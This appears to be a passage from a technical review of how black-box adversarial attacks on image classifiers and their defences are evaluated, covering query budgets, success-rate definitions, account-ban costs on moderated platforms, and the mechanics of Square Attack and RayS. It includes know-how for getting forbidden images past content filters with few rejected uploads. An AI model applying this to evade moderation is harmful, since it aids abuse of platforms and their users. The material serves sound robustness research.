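A query budget means little if the program leaves out some of an attack's queries, such as those used to find a starting image or the class boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues recorded how many queries six attacks needed on the undefended ResNet-50, and what share of those queries the attacks used to measure the distance to the boundary, mostly by binary search. OPT and Sign-OPT are label-only attacks that estimate how this distance changes with direction.

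| Attack | Median distance reached | Median queries | Share spent measuring distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 10 (ℓ2) | 9,731 | 98% |
| Boundary Attack | 10 (ℓ2) | 4,555 | 0% |
| Sign-OPT | 10 (ℓ2) | 2,873 | 23% |
| HopSkipJump | 10 (ℓ2) | 1,752 | 7% |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 3,591 | 8% |
| RayS | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 328 | 64% |

If a program didn't count these distance measurements, OPT would appear to need about 200 queries and to be the fastest ℓ2 attack instead of the slowest. HopSkipJump's count would hardly change.

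The Boundary Attack figure also depends heavily on the setup. Debenedetti and colleagues reached a median of 10 in 4,555 queries, while Chen and colleagues measured about 32 after 5,000 on the same type of network. Debenedetti and colleagues describe starting from an ordinary photograph of another class, and they changed some default settings, which may explain the difference. In both sets of results, the attack would still be well outside the PuriDefense limit of 5.0 at 2,500 queries.

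Caps on iterations can also hide unequal query budgets. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) caps its own attack, ECLIPSE, at 1,000 iterations, Square Attack at 10,000 and SimBA at 100,000. One ECLIPSE iteration uses many queries because it tries changes at a batch of pixel positions and then tests the combined result. Readers can't tell from the caps alone which attack had the largest query budget.

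When a defence is randomised, researchers should count each submission to the system as one query, however many times the system runs its network internally. The attacker may submit the same image k times and average the scores, which divides the noise by √k. This uses k queries, so with k = 10 a budget of 2,500 covers only 250 different images. If the defence itself runs the network ten times on one submitted image and takes a vote, that counts as one query.

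Average query counts can mislead even when they include every query, because papers often average only over successful attacks. In *Prior Convictions*, NES averaged 1,735 queries on Inception-v3 and failed on 22.2% of the images. An improved attack that reused information from earlier steps averaged slightly more, 1,781, but failed on only 11.6%. Its average was higher because it broke harder images. On the images that NES had also broken, it averaged only 1,214 queries. A defence could similarly make an attack look faster by stopping it on all but the easiest images.

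### What counts as a success

Papers differ on which images they count in the success rate. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues use the usual rate, which leaves out images that the model misclassified before the attack. If a model classifies 765 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack breaks 200 of them, this rate is 26%. Counting every image misclassified after the attack, including the 235 that were wrong from the start, would give 43.5%, and would give an attack that did nothing a success rate of 23.5%.

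For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues calculate the success rate over all the images, because even a misclassified image may not have the label the attacker wants. Ilyas and colleagues count a targeted attack as a failure if the model returns any other wrong label. An attack can therefore have a low targeted success rate and still cause many misclassifications, so a paper that reports only the targeted rate can make an undefended classifier look stronger than it is. This distinction disappears for a detector with two labels, such as "explicit" and "not explicit".

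The program must also check the label and the distance on the same image. It should do this throughout the run, because HopSkipJump's final image can be further from the original than the best one it found. If the defence is randomised, one wrong answer during the search may be luck, so the researcher should resubmit the chosen image several times, without counting these queries towards the attacker's budget, and report how often the model misclassifies it.

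Rounding to whole pixel levels can also change the result. If an attack uses the full limit of 0.05, or 12.75 levels, rounding the change up to 13 exceeds the limit, and rounding it down to 12 may restore the original label. The risk is greatest for attacks such as HopSkipJump, which finish very close to the decision boundary. Researchers should round the image before checking its label and distance.

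Debenedetti and colleagues had to deal with rounding when they attacked a commercial detector of explicit images. The attacks they studied use binary searches that distinguish images differing by far less than one pixel level, and the service could not receive such images. With steps of a full level, their improved version of RayS needed 79 rejected queries to reach a median change of 32/255. On three classifiers they ran themselves, it reached 8/255 after 103 to 181 rejected queries. They think rounding is the likely reason the service was harder to fool, although they couldn't inspect its classifier.

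Image compression may undo even more attacks. Panebianco and colleagues saved adversarial images as JPEG files and counted how many lost less than 0.05 of the model's confidence in the wrong class. Only 15% of the Square Attack images and 2% of the SimBA images did, out of 150 for each attack. They tested a local ResNet, not a live service. If a paper makes claims about a website that compresses uploads, it should include compression in the attacked system for both the defended and the undefended rows, so that the attacker can search for changes that survive it.

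### Why a small budget can be realistic

Price gives attackers of real services little reason to limit their queries, though they have other good reasons to do so. At the Clarifai rate, 2,500 paid queries cost $6 and 20,000 cost $48.

The cost of getting caught is more serious. Someone trying to post a forbidden picture has to submit versions that the filter may recognise and reject. Debenedetti and colleagues call these flagged queries and write the total cost as

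cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a rejected one. In their tests on the undefended ResNet-50, treating the original class as forbidden, at least half the queries in every standard attack were flagged. The share was 84% for Boundary Attack.

They used social networks' published rules in 2023 to estimate how heavily to weight flagged queries. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, and Facebook let users upload 1,000 photographs to an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day but suspended accounts for repeated violations, which they guessed meant five to ten. From these rules, they estimated that one flagged query should count as roughly 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones.

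A HopSkipJump attack with 2,500 queries would produce about 1,250 flagged queries. At seven flagged queries per account, the attacker would need about 180 accounts to alter one picture. On this view, 2,500 queries is a generous budget, and almost no real attacker would use 20,000.

The platform may also detect the attack. Panebianco and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones by their frequency patterns. For Square Attack, it scored an adversarial image higher than an ordinary one about 96% of the time. This supports the defender's case, because Square Attack was the only attack that broke the undefended model in the PuriDefense test. But the detection test used a perturbation limit of 0.1, more than six times 4/255, and smaller changes would probably be harder to detect.

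### Measuring the cost that a defence adds

These arguments can justify a claim about how many queries an attack needs. But if HopSkipJump at 2,500 queries is the realistic threat, an undefended ResNet-50 already resists it on 86% of the images it classifies correctly.

Developers of a defence need to show that it makes attacks harder. One measure is the number of queries an attacker needs to break half of the originally correct images at a fixed ε, with and without the defence. Under Square Attack, the undefended ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 37.6% after 200 queries, so breaking half the images took slightly fewer than 200. PuriDefense kept 89% of its clean accuracy after 2,500. The defence therefore increased the number of queries this version of the attack needs by a factor of at least 12, although both budgets are small.

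HopSkipJump gives no such ratio, because it never fooled the undefended model on half of the images. Researchers could get one by continuing the attack until it does, even if no real attacker would use that many queries. If the attack needed 8,000 queries on the undefended model and 80,000 on the defended one, the defence would have increased the number of queries tenfold. If it needed 8,000 on both, the models would have been equally hard for it to fool, as their tie at 2,500 queries suggested. An attack that needs fewer queries could distinguish between these cases within the original budget.

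For services that punish rejected submissions, Debenedetti and colleagues propose measuring defences by "the number of flagged queries before an attack is effective". On the undefended ResNet-50, reaching a median perturbation of 8/255 took 1,789 flagged queries with HopSkipJump, 244 with RayS and 103 with their version of RayS. At seven flagged queries per account, an attacker would need about 256, 35 and 15 accounts. Testing with HopSkipJump alone would therefore overstate the undefended model's protection about seventeenfold.

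The filter flags about half the queries in a binary search, so the 103-query version instead starts at an accepted image and moves towards a rejected one in tiny steps until the filter flags a query. This takes many more queries, but only the last is flagged.

Reducing flagged queries can make an attack need more accounts overall if it adds too many accepted queries. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out that a version of HopSkipJump designed to reduce flagged queries makes about a million accepted queries for every 100 flagged ones. Using limits for X, formerly Twitter, of ten violations per account and 2,400 posts a day, they calculate that the flagged queries would use up ten accounts and the accepted ones about 400. The daily limit is published, but the violation limit is an assumption. They also count an account as lost once it reaches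 the daily limit, although an attacker could wait until the next day and use it again.

Their own method adjusts the search to the weight given to flagged queries. If a flagged query counts c times as much as an accepted one, the attacker tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the accepted image to the rejected one, instead of the midpoint. With c = 1,000, the weighted query total for binary search was about 2.5 times that of this method. An attack designed for the same weights may beat a defence with a much lower total than ordinary HopSkipJump needs, so a claim about the total needed to beat a defence requires a test with such an attack.

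An attacker with several images can also use the full per-image budget on each one. HopSkipJump succeeds on 13.7% of images against the undefended ResNet-50, so an attacker who has ten suitable images and needs only one to get through has about a 77% chance of success, assuming the attempts are independent. That would take up to 25,000 queries, ten times the budget in the table.

Tests on live services can show which costs are realistic, but they rarely include an undefended baseline. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked the commercial detector with 200 images, whereas earlier tests had typically used three to five. Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries to reach a median change of 32/255, and 172 of them were flagged. Their version needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. If each account were allowed seven flagged queries, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. The service imposed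 no such limit and charged the same for every query. The experiment compares two attacks on one system, but it can't show how much any protection in that system adds, because outsiders can't switch it off.

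## Undefended results in other studies of black-box defences

In the PuriDefense test, an undefended ResNet-50 withstood most attempts by NES, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. Undefended ImageNet models did far worse in four other papers on black-box defences, published between 2022 and 2026. This set of papers is too small and selective to show how common weak attacks are in the field, but it gives a range of settings at which undefended models fail.

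All four papers propose defences that alter the scores a model returns. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) adds random noise to the scores whenever the highest one is low, which tends to happen near a boundary between classes. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) passes the margin through a jagged function, so a smaller reported margin may correspond to a larger true one. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) by a new random number for each query. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) calculates false scores that steer the attacker away from the true gradient.

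The 2026 papers also re-test older defences, including the random noise defence of Qin and colleagues, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA; Sizhe Chen and colleagues, 2022) and Randomized Feature Defense (Hung-Quang and colleagues, 2024). AAA reshapes the scores so that the attacker's loss slopes the wrong way in places, and Randomized Feature Defense adds noise inside the network. The results given here for these three defences come from the re-tests, and the original papers may have used other settings.

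The next table lists attack success rates on undefended ImageNet models. Bandit, the improved attack from *Prior Convictions*, reuses earlier gradient estimates. SignHunter estimates only the sign of each gradient value, and ZO-signSGD estimates the gradient in much the same way as NES. Attacks are untargeted unless marked otherwise.

| Paper | Date | Model | Attack | Limit | Query cap | Undefended success rate |
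|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aithal and Li | 2022 | Inception-v3 or ResNet-50 | NES with scores, targeted | None | 10,000 (probably) | 100% |
| | | | NES with labels only, targeted | None | 10,000 (probably) | 90% |
| | | | Boundary Attack, targeted | None | 10,000 (probably) | 100% |
| | | | HopSkipJump, targeted | None | 10,000 (probably) | 100% |
| | | | Square | ℓ2, chosen from undefended runs | Not stated | 100% |
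| Fu and colleagues | February 2026 | WideResNet-50 | Square | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 2,500 | 98.4% |
| | | RegNet-Y | Square | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 2,500 | 96.9% |
| | | MaxViT-T | Square | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 2,500 | 84.9% |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | July 2026 | ResNet-50 | NES | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.3% |
| | | | Bandit | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.6% |
| | | | Square | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 100% |
| | | | SignHunter | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 100% |
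| | | | ZO-signSGD | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 79.2% |
| | | | Bandit | ℓ2, 5.0 | 10,000 | 99.5% |
| | | | Square | ℓ2, 5.0 | 10,000 | 98.5% |
| Javeri and colleagues | October 2026 | ResNet-50 | Bandit | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 1,000 | 87.1% |
| | | | Square | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 1,000 | 99.5% |
| | | ViT-B/16 | Bandit | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 1,000 | 76.5% |
| | | | Square | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 1,000 | 97.9% |

NES broke nearly every undefended model in the two papers that used it with the model's output scores, but it succeeded on 20.0% of images in the PuriDefense test. Only the 2022 paper includes Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. Their 100% success rates are misleading because the paper counted an attack as successful no matter how far the altered image was from the original.

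None of the four papers uses PuriDefense's pair of budgets, 200 and 2,500 queries, so they don't show where the pair came from. Fu and colleagues also use 2,500, but their paper appeared two years after PuriDefense.

### Gains that a strong attack can measure

Dashtbani and colleagues ran NES with a step size of 0.005 and 60 samples per gradient estimate. At one query per sample, 10,000 queries allow 166 steps, and a pixel value that moves in the same direction at each step reaches the limit of 0.05 in ten steps. In the PuriDefense test, no pixel value could reach its limit during the whole run.

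*Prior Convictions* ran NES with the same query cap, probably the same threshold, and a step twice as large. The attack failed on 10.4% of images for a ResNet-50, compared with 0.7% here. The smaller step here may have helped, but the code, images and number of samples may also have differed.

ZO-signSGD used the same step size and number of samples as NES but failed on 21% of the images. It still succeeded against the undefended model often enough to reveal a large benefit from a defence.

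For a model with about 76% clean accuracy, the success rates convert to the following percentage-point gains over no defence. The random noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the random multiplier for the logits lies between 0.5 and 1,000. AAA refers to the sine-shaped version of that defence, which Dashtbani and colleagues did not test against NES.

| Defence | NES, largest gain | NES, observed gain | Square, largest gain | Square, observed gain |
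|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 73 | 12 | 74 | 18 |
| Boundary Defense | 73 | 15 | 74 | 9 |
| Randomized Feature Defense | 75 | 15 | 76 | 17 |
| Random Logit Scaling | 75 | 32 | 76 | 39 |
| AAA | – | – | 76 | 33 |

PuriDefense could have gained at most 5.5 points under NES, whereas every defence here could have gained more than 70. With 1,000 test images, differences of 3 or 4 points may be chance, so the three older defences are roughly level under NES. Random Logit Scaling's lead is much too large to be chance.

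Random noise also does much worse under the stronger attack. It had the best NES score of any defence in the PuriDefense ImageNet table, at 63.0%, but here it keeps only about 12% accuracy under NES. The two results don't contradict each other, because the threshold here is three times as large and the budget four times as large, and the noise levels may differ too. Still, a reader who saw only the first result might think that random noise makes NES harmless.

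A limit of 0.05 is useful for comparing defended models because their results still differ there, although it is more than three times the RobustBench threshold and undefended models may be bound to fail. Dashtbani and colleagues also tried 0.1, which is less useful. At that limit, Square Attack succeeds on 97% to 99% of images for random noise, Boundary Defense and Randomized Feature Defense, so the rates no longer separate these three older defences. For Random Logit Scaling, it succeeds on 87%.

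Fu and colleagues checked the strength of several attacks before choosing one. They found Bandit and SignHunter "not strong enough to yield meaningful experimental results" and used only Square Attack. This is good practice, although they don't report the figures for the attacks they dropped. SignHunter's weakness is surprising, because it succeeded on every image against the undefended ResNet-50 of Dashtbani and colleagues, in 314 queries on average. With that average, at least 87% of the images must have taken fewer than 2,500 queries. The networks Fu and colleagues attacked may have been harder to break, or their attack settings may have been worse.

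Fu and colleagues used only images that the undefended model classified correctly, so its clean accuracy is 100%. Their defence never changes the predicted label, so its clean accuracy is also 100%. The largest gain the defence could show is therefore the attack success rate on the undefended model, given in the first table, which is 98.4 points for WideResNet-50, 96.9 for RegNet-Y and 84.9 for MaxViT-T. The observed gains were 70.7, 73.3 and 75.9 points, respectively.

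The undefended row also helps compare networks. With the defence, MaxViT-T keeps 91.0% accuracy and WideResNet-50 only 72.3%, a difference of almost 19 points. Without it, Square Attack leaves MaxViT-T with 15.1% accuracy and WideResNet-50 with 1.6%, so 13.5 points of that difference were already there.

One version of an attack can break an undefended model while another version fails to. Fu and colleagues modified Square Attack so that it sometimes accepts a change that looks worse, which helps it escape the traps their defence sets. On WideResNet-50, this version lowered the defended model's accuracy from 72.3% to 60.9%, the lowest score in its column, but it left the undefended model with 58.1%. The defence could therefore have gained at most 41.9 points under this version, and the 2.8 points it did gain are a poor measure of its benefit. An attack that handled the traps without losing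 so much strength might push the defended model's accuracy much lower than 60.9%.

### The same attacks with a tenth of the queries

Javeri and colleagues attacked the same type of ResNet-50 as Dashtbani and colleagues, with the same thresholds, but allowed 1,000 queries rather than 10,000. Both teams also tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, though possibly not the same trained copy. The two papers come from the same university and share an author. The table compares success rates on the undefended models.

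| Model | Attack | Limit | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Bandit | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 87.1% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Square | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | SignHunter | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.0% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | Bandit | ℓ2, 1.0 | 82.7% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | Square | ℓ2, 1.0 | 87.8% | 97.8% |

At 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm, raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries makes little difference to Square Attack, but it reduces Bandit's failure rate on the ImageNet images from 13% to 0.4%. The same budget can therefore be ample for one attack and slightly too small for another on the same network.

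The average query counts give some indication of how much of Bandit's improvement came from the larger budget. Its successful attacks on the ResNet-50 took 252 queries on average under the smaller cap and 428 under the larger one. If the runs differed only in the cap, the additional images Bandit broke under the larger one took about 1,650 queries each on average, which is plausible.

Square Attack's results also fail this check. It averaged 134 queries on the ResNet-50 with a cap of 1,000 but only 74 with a cap of 10,000. Raising the cap on an otherwise identical attack can only add slower successes, so the average should have risen. The two tests must have differed in something else, such as the images or the size of the first squares, and that difference could also account for part of Bandit's improvement.

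The undefended models don't look robust at either budget, and even at 87.1%, a defence that loses no clean accuracy could still gain about 66 points. These papers avoided PuriDefense's problem at 1,000 queries, less than half of PuriDefense's larger budget, by using a threshold of 0.05 and attacks that need few queries.

Dashtbani and colleagues also report how attack success grows from 1,000 to 10,000 queries, but only for defended models. For Random Logit Scaling with its widest range, the rate rises only from 44.5% to 46.2%, which they take as a sign of genuine robustness. It seems likely, however, that the rate levelled off because the search got stuck, since a version of Square Attack that averages the outputs of repeated queries succeeded on more than 70% of images in a similar test.

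### Success rates without a distance limit

Aithal and Li report the only decision-based attacks in this set. In their targeted tests on 100 ImageNet images, an attack succeeds if the final image has the target label, whatever its distance from the original. A decision-based attacker can begin with a photograph of the target class, which already meets this definition, so an attacker who stopped there would succeed on every image. Aithal and Li acknowledge that these attacks always succeed when there is no defence, though their label-only version of NES reached 90%.

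The distances give a better idea of what the attacks achieved. Like Dong and colleagues, Aithal and Li report a typical change per value instead of the total ℓ2 length. The median was 0.08 for Boundary Attack and 0.03 for HopSkipJump. If pixels run from 0 to 1, these correspond to total ℓ2 lengths of about 31 and 12 on a 224 by 224 image, and more on Inception-v3's larger inputs.

In the PuriDefense test, Boundary Attack had an ℓ2 limit of 5.0 and a success rate of 15.2%. Under that limit, most of the Boundary Attack images counted as successes in the 100% result would also have been failures. The distances aren't directly comparable, because targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, but much of the gap between 15.2% and 100% still comes from the definition of success.

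Success rate is also misleading for models that other researchers have found to be robust. Aithal and Li ran HopSkipJump with no limit on six CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and report a success rate of 100% for all six, the same as for an ordinary model. This makes robust models look undefended, the opposite of the problem in the PuriDefense table, where weak attacks with a strict limit made an undefended model look robust.

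Boundary Defense lowers HopSkipJump's targeted success rate on ImageNet from 100% to 0%, but part of this fall may also come from the definition of success. When the highest score is below 0.3, the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all thousand scores. The largest of a thousand such values is typically about 0.32, so the noise often determines the label. The model may then return a random wrong class, and the attack counts as a failure because that class isn't the target.

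For untargeted attacks, Aithal and Li recognise that any heavily distorted image would count as a success, so they add a distance limit. But they choose the limit separately for each attack. To guarantee a success rate of almost 100% without the defence, they find the smallest limit at which the attack reaches that rate and then multiply it (by ten for AutoZOOM, a score-based attack).

This procedure gives a weak attack a larger limit, so results on the undefended model no longer show whether the attack is strong. For AutoZOOM on ImageNet, the limit was 1.5. By the paper's definition of distance, this allows a typical change of 1.5 per pixel value, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit therefore excluded nothing, unless the pixels had a different scale or the limit used a different measure of distance.

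The stated query budgets are hard to interpret too. Aithal and Li raised the cap from 10,000 to ten billion queries and found little change in the defended results. Ten billion queries would take about 116 days for a single image at a thousand queries a second, so the attacks almost certainly stopped long before the cap.

Aithal and Li report that Boundary Defense cut the targeted success rate of NES from 100% to 8%. In a later test by Dashtbani and colleagues, untargeted NES still succeeded on 78% of images. Part of the gap is because untargeted attacks are easier, but the two groups may also have tested different defences. Dashtbani and colleagues describe Boundary Defense as adding noise to the logits and don't mention the score threshold, which is central to the original method.

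### Why the 2026 papers leave out decision-based attacks

Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues point out that their defences change only the scores, never the label. Javeri and colleagues also design theirs to keep the label. A label-only attack such as HopSkipJump therefore receives the same answers with or without the defence, and would do equally well in both cases, apart from chance. In a table, this result would look much like the tie between PuriDefense and no defence, unless the attack was strong enough to leave both models near zero accuracy.

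Dashtbani and colleagues justify leaving out decision-based attacks on the grounds that these need thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks need dozens. But they allow the attacker 10,000 queries, which is enough for HopSkipJump to work within their ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. In its inventors' tests on an undefended ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ distance after 5,000 queries was 0.017, about a third of that limit. It would probably succeed on well over half the images, and Random Logit Scaling would do nothing to stop it. Square Attack succeeded on only 49% with that defence in place.

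The same problem affects the other two papers, though less clearly. At Fu and colleagues' budget of 2,500 queries, HopSkipJump's median was probably about 0.03, so it should break more than half the images for a ResNet-50. On their defended WideResNet-50, standard Square Attack broke 28% and their best modified version broke 39%. At Javeri and colleagues' limit of 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median was 0.057, so it should break slightly fewer than half. Bandit broke 36% on their defended ResNet-50. The HopSkipJump estimates come from a small test, and newer networks may be harder to fool.

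Random noise, Randomized Feature Defense and PuriDefense can change the label, so a decision-based test could show a real benefit for them. Guo and colleagues were right to include decision-based attacks when testing PuriDefense. With a threshold of 0.05 instead of 4/255, HopSkipJump could probably have found adversarial examples for more than half of the images that the undefended ResNet-50 classified correctly, within the same budget.

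## Tests that show whether an attack is strong enough

The estimate that HopSkipJump could break more than half of the images at a threshold of 0.05 comes from its inventors' measurements, and a later test contradicts it. In *RayS*, Chen and Gu (2020) ran HopSkipJump at that threshold on 1,000 ImageNet images that an undefended ResNet-50 classified correctly. It succeeded on only 19.9% of them with up to 10,000 queries per image.

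Half of HopSkipJump's successful attacks took 183 queries or fewer, so it broke about 10% of the images almost at once and only another 10% in the remaining 9,800 queries. It also made little progress after its first 200 queries in the PuriDefense test. Chen and Gu suggest that HopSkipJump works efficiently on the most vulnerable images but poorly on harder ones. A fault in the code or settings seems at least as likely, because Debenedetti and colleagues got much better results with HopSkipJump on the same type of network. Chen and Gu's version broke 99.7% of CIFAR-10 images, so the problem affected only the larger images. Rounding away the attack's tiny probes could cause this, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

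A researcher who downloads HopSkipJump can't know in advance which of these results that copy will match.

### Reproducing a published result

The researcher can check whether an attack is strong enough by running it on a public undefended model with the settings of a published experiment. The table gives results to aim for on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a cap of 10,000 queries. The score-based results come from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), and the label-only results come from Chen and Gu. The median query counts cover successful attacks only.

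| Attack | Attacker sees | Limit | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Scores | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 100% | 11 |
| SignHunter | Scores | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.9% | 39 |
| Bandit | Scores | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 98.6% | 136 |
| Square | Scores | ℓ2, 5 | 99.3% | 170 |
| Bandit | Scores | ℓ2, 5 | 93.2% | 392 |
| SimBA-DCT | Scores | ℓ2, 5 | 87.3% | 467 |
| RayS | Label | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.8% | 296 |
| Sign-OPT | Label | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 36.0% | 2,434 |
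| HopSkipJump | Label | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 19.9% | 183 |
| OPT | Label | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 14.2% | 656 |

SimBA-DCT is a version of SimBA that builds its changes from wave patterns instead of single pixels. Its result can be compared directly with the PuriDefense table because both tests used the same ℓ2 limit and type of network. Half of the successful SimBA-DCT attacks took 467 queries or fewer, so the attack had broken about 44% of the images by that point. In the PuriDefense test, SimBA broke 34% in 2,500 queries. PuriDefense may have used the single-pixel version, which could explain the gap, but so could a poor choice of step size.

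Small differences from a published figure don't matter, because with 1,000 images in each test, chance alone can move a success rate near 87% by about 3 points. A result of 70% would mean something is wrong, and the researcher should find the cause before attacking any defence.

When published results disagree, as they do for HopSkipJump, it helps to run several attacks in the same program. *BlackboxBench* (2023) collects 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks in a single code base, with results on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* also comes with code for its own attack and every attack in its comparison.

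Implementations of the same attack can vary greatly in strength. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, using default settings for nearly all of them and a cap of 2,000 passes through the network. It scored each by its optimality, which is 100% if the attack always matches the smallest change found by any of the attacks. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the original code for APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9%. The ART library's version scored 26% because it restarts the search five times by default and wastes much of its budget of passes.

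An attack's original code isn't always its best implementation. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 39.1% in the ℓ∞ norm, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The two used different loss functions by default. Cinà and colleagues leave gradient-free attacks for future work, so their ranking doesn't cover NES, Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump.

### Varying the query budget and the threshold

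Once the attack reproduces a known result, the researcher can use the settings planned for the defence and raise the query budget until the undefended model's accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking that the success rate doesn't change. They note that white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, whereas black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

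The long run is meant to diagnose the attack, so it doesn't have to use the same query budget as the paper's main table. Suppose the undefended model keeps 66% accuracy after 2,500 queries. If accuracy falls to 5% by 40,000, the attack works but needs more queries than the test allows. If accuracy is still 66%, the attack is stuck, and more queries won't help. On an undefended model, a flat accuracy curve is therefore reassuring only if it flattens near zero. On a model with some real robustness, it can flatten much higher. Chen and Gu attacked five such models with RayS for up to 40,000 queries, and accuracy settled after about 10,000.

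The next step is to raise ε. Accuracy should never go up as ε increases, and it should fall to chance when ε is large enough. Carlini and colleagues point out that an ε of 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm lets an attacker turn any picture into solid grey. Every picture then looks the same, so no classifier can do better than chance, which is 0.1% for ImageNet's thousand classes and 10% for CIFAR-10's ten. If the measured accuracy at 0.5 is well above chance, the attack has failed, whatever defence the model has.

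This test would probably have shown that the NES settings in the PuriDefense paper made the attack too weak. If the attack used signed steps, they were too small to reach even the 4/255 limit, so raising the limit to 0.5 would have left the undefended model's accuracy at about 61%.

The test is less useful for label-only attacks because, with no limit on the change, they succeed as soon as they find a misclassified starting image. But some implementations fail to find one. Cinà and colleagues tested Foolbox's implementation of the Brendel and Bethge attack, a gradient-based relative of Boundary Attack that also starts from a misclassified image. With no limit, its ℓ∞ version succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images. Measuring HopSkipJump's success rate with no limit would show whether failure to find starting images caused its strange CIFAR-10 results in the PuriDefense paper.

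More queries should never make an attack less successful against a model that always gives the same answer to the same image, provided the attack keeps the best image it has found, which many programs don't do. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four popular libraries, including Foolbox and ART, returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. When they repeated the published test of a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, this error hid successful attacks on 33% of the images.

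Cinà and colleagues wrap the model in a small program that counts every query, stores the closest adversarial image so far and stops the attack when the query budget runs out. A black-box attack reaches the model only through queries, so the wrapper would work with NES or HopSkipJump without changing their code. Its log would also show how accuracy falls as queries increase.

Carlini and colleagues describe two more useful checks. The first is to try random noise, with a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images. If this finds adversarial images that the attack missed, the attack needs improving. The second, for randomised defences, is to fix the random choice so that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and check that the attack now succeeds.

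Testing PuriDefense without randomness would mean using the same purifiers for every query. Guo and colleagues didn't report such a test, but they did run DISCO, a similar purifier, without randomness. Square Attack cut DISCO's accuracy to 5.1%, while NES, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump all left it above 60%. These last three attacks evidently failed for reasons other than randomness.

### Square Attack

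If an undefended model keeps high accuracy under an attack, the researcher needs to know whether a better attack would lower that accuracy further within the same limits. When the attacker can see the model's scores, the usual comparison is Square Attack.

In the ℓ∞ version, Andriushchenko and colleagues begin by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, every red value moves by the full ε, either up or down at random, and so do the green and blue values. The attack then repeats three steps:

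1. Choose a square at a random position in the image.
2. For each colour, choose up or down at random, and set every value in the square to its original level plus or minus ε.
3. Submit the image. If the margin has fallen, keep the change. Otherwise, undo it.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels on a 224 by 224 picture. Their area halves at fixed points in the run, until they are about three pixels wide after 8,000 of 10,000 queries. If the attack is allowed fewer queries, the halvings come proportionally sooner.

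Each Square Attack trial uses one query, whereas a single NES step uses dozens. Square Attack also has no step size to set incorrectly, because it always keeps almost every pixel value at its limit.

Squares suit most image classifiers because convolutional networks slide small square filters across the picture, and a square patch contains more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an undefended ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05. The attack needed 73 queries on average when it used squares of a single colour, 153 when it moved each value in the square up or down independently, and 401 when it scattered those independent changes over the whole image. The stripes also help. On VGG16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

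Square Attack can even find adversarial images that white-box attacks miss. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. At an ℓ2 limit of 2.0, PGD with 100 random restarts reduced its accuracy to 59.8%, while Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%. A white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well, so the network's gradients must have given PGD poor search directions.

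### RayS and newer label-only attacks

Square Attack needs scores, so it isn't a fair comparison for Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump. RayS, by Chen and Gu, needs only labels. It describes each direction by a plus or minus sign for every pixel value. It moves all the values by the same amount, each up or down according to its sign, and measures how far they must go before the label changes. The attacker wants the direction with the shortest distance.

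RayS starts its search with all the signs positive. The attacker flips the signs in one block of values and submits the image that lies in this new direction at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is still correct, the new direction is no better, and the attacker drops it after a single query. If the label is wrong, the attacker uses a binary search to find the shorter distance. After trying every block, the attacker splits the blocks in half and goes through them again. Like Square Attack, RayS has no step size.

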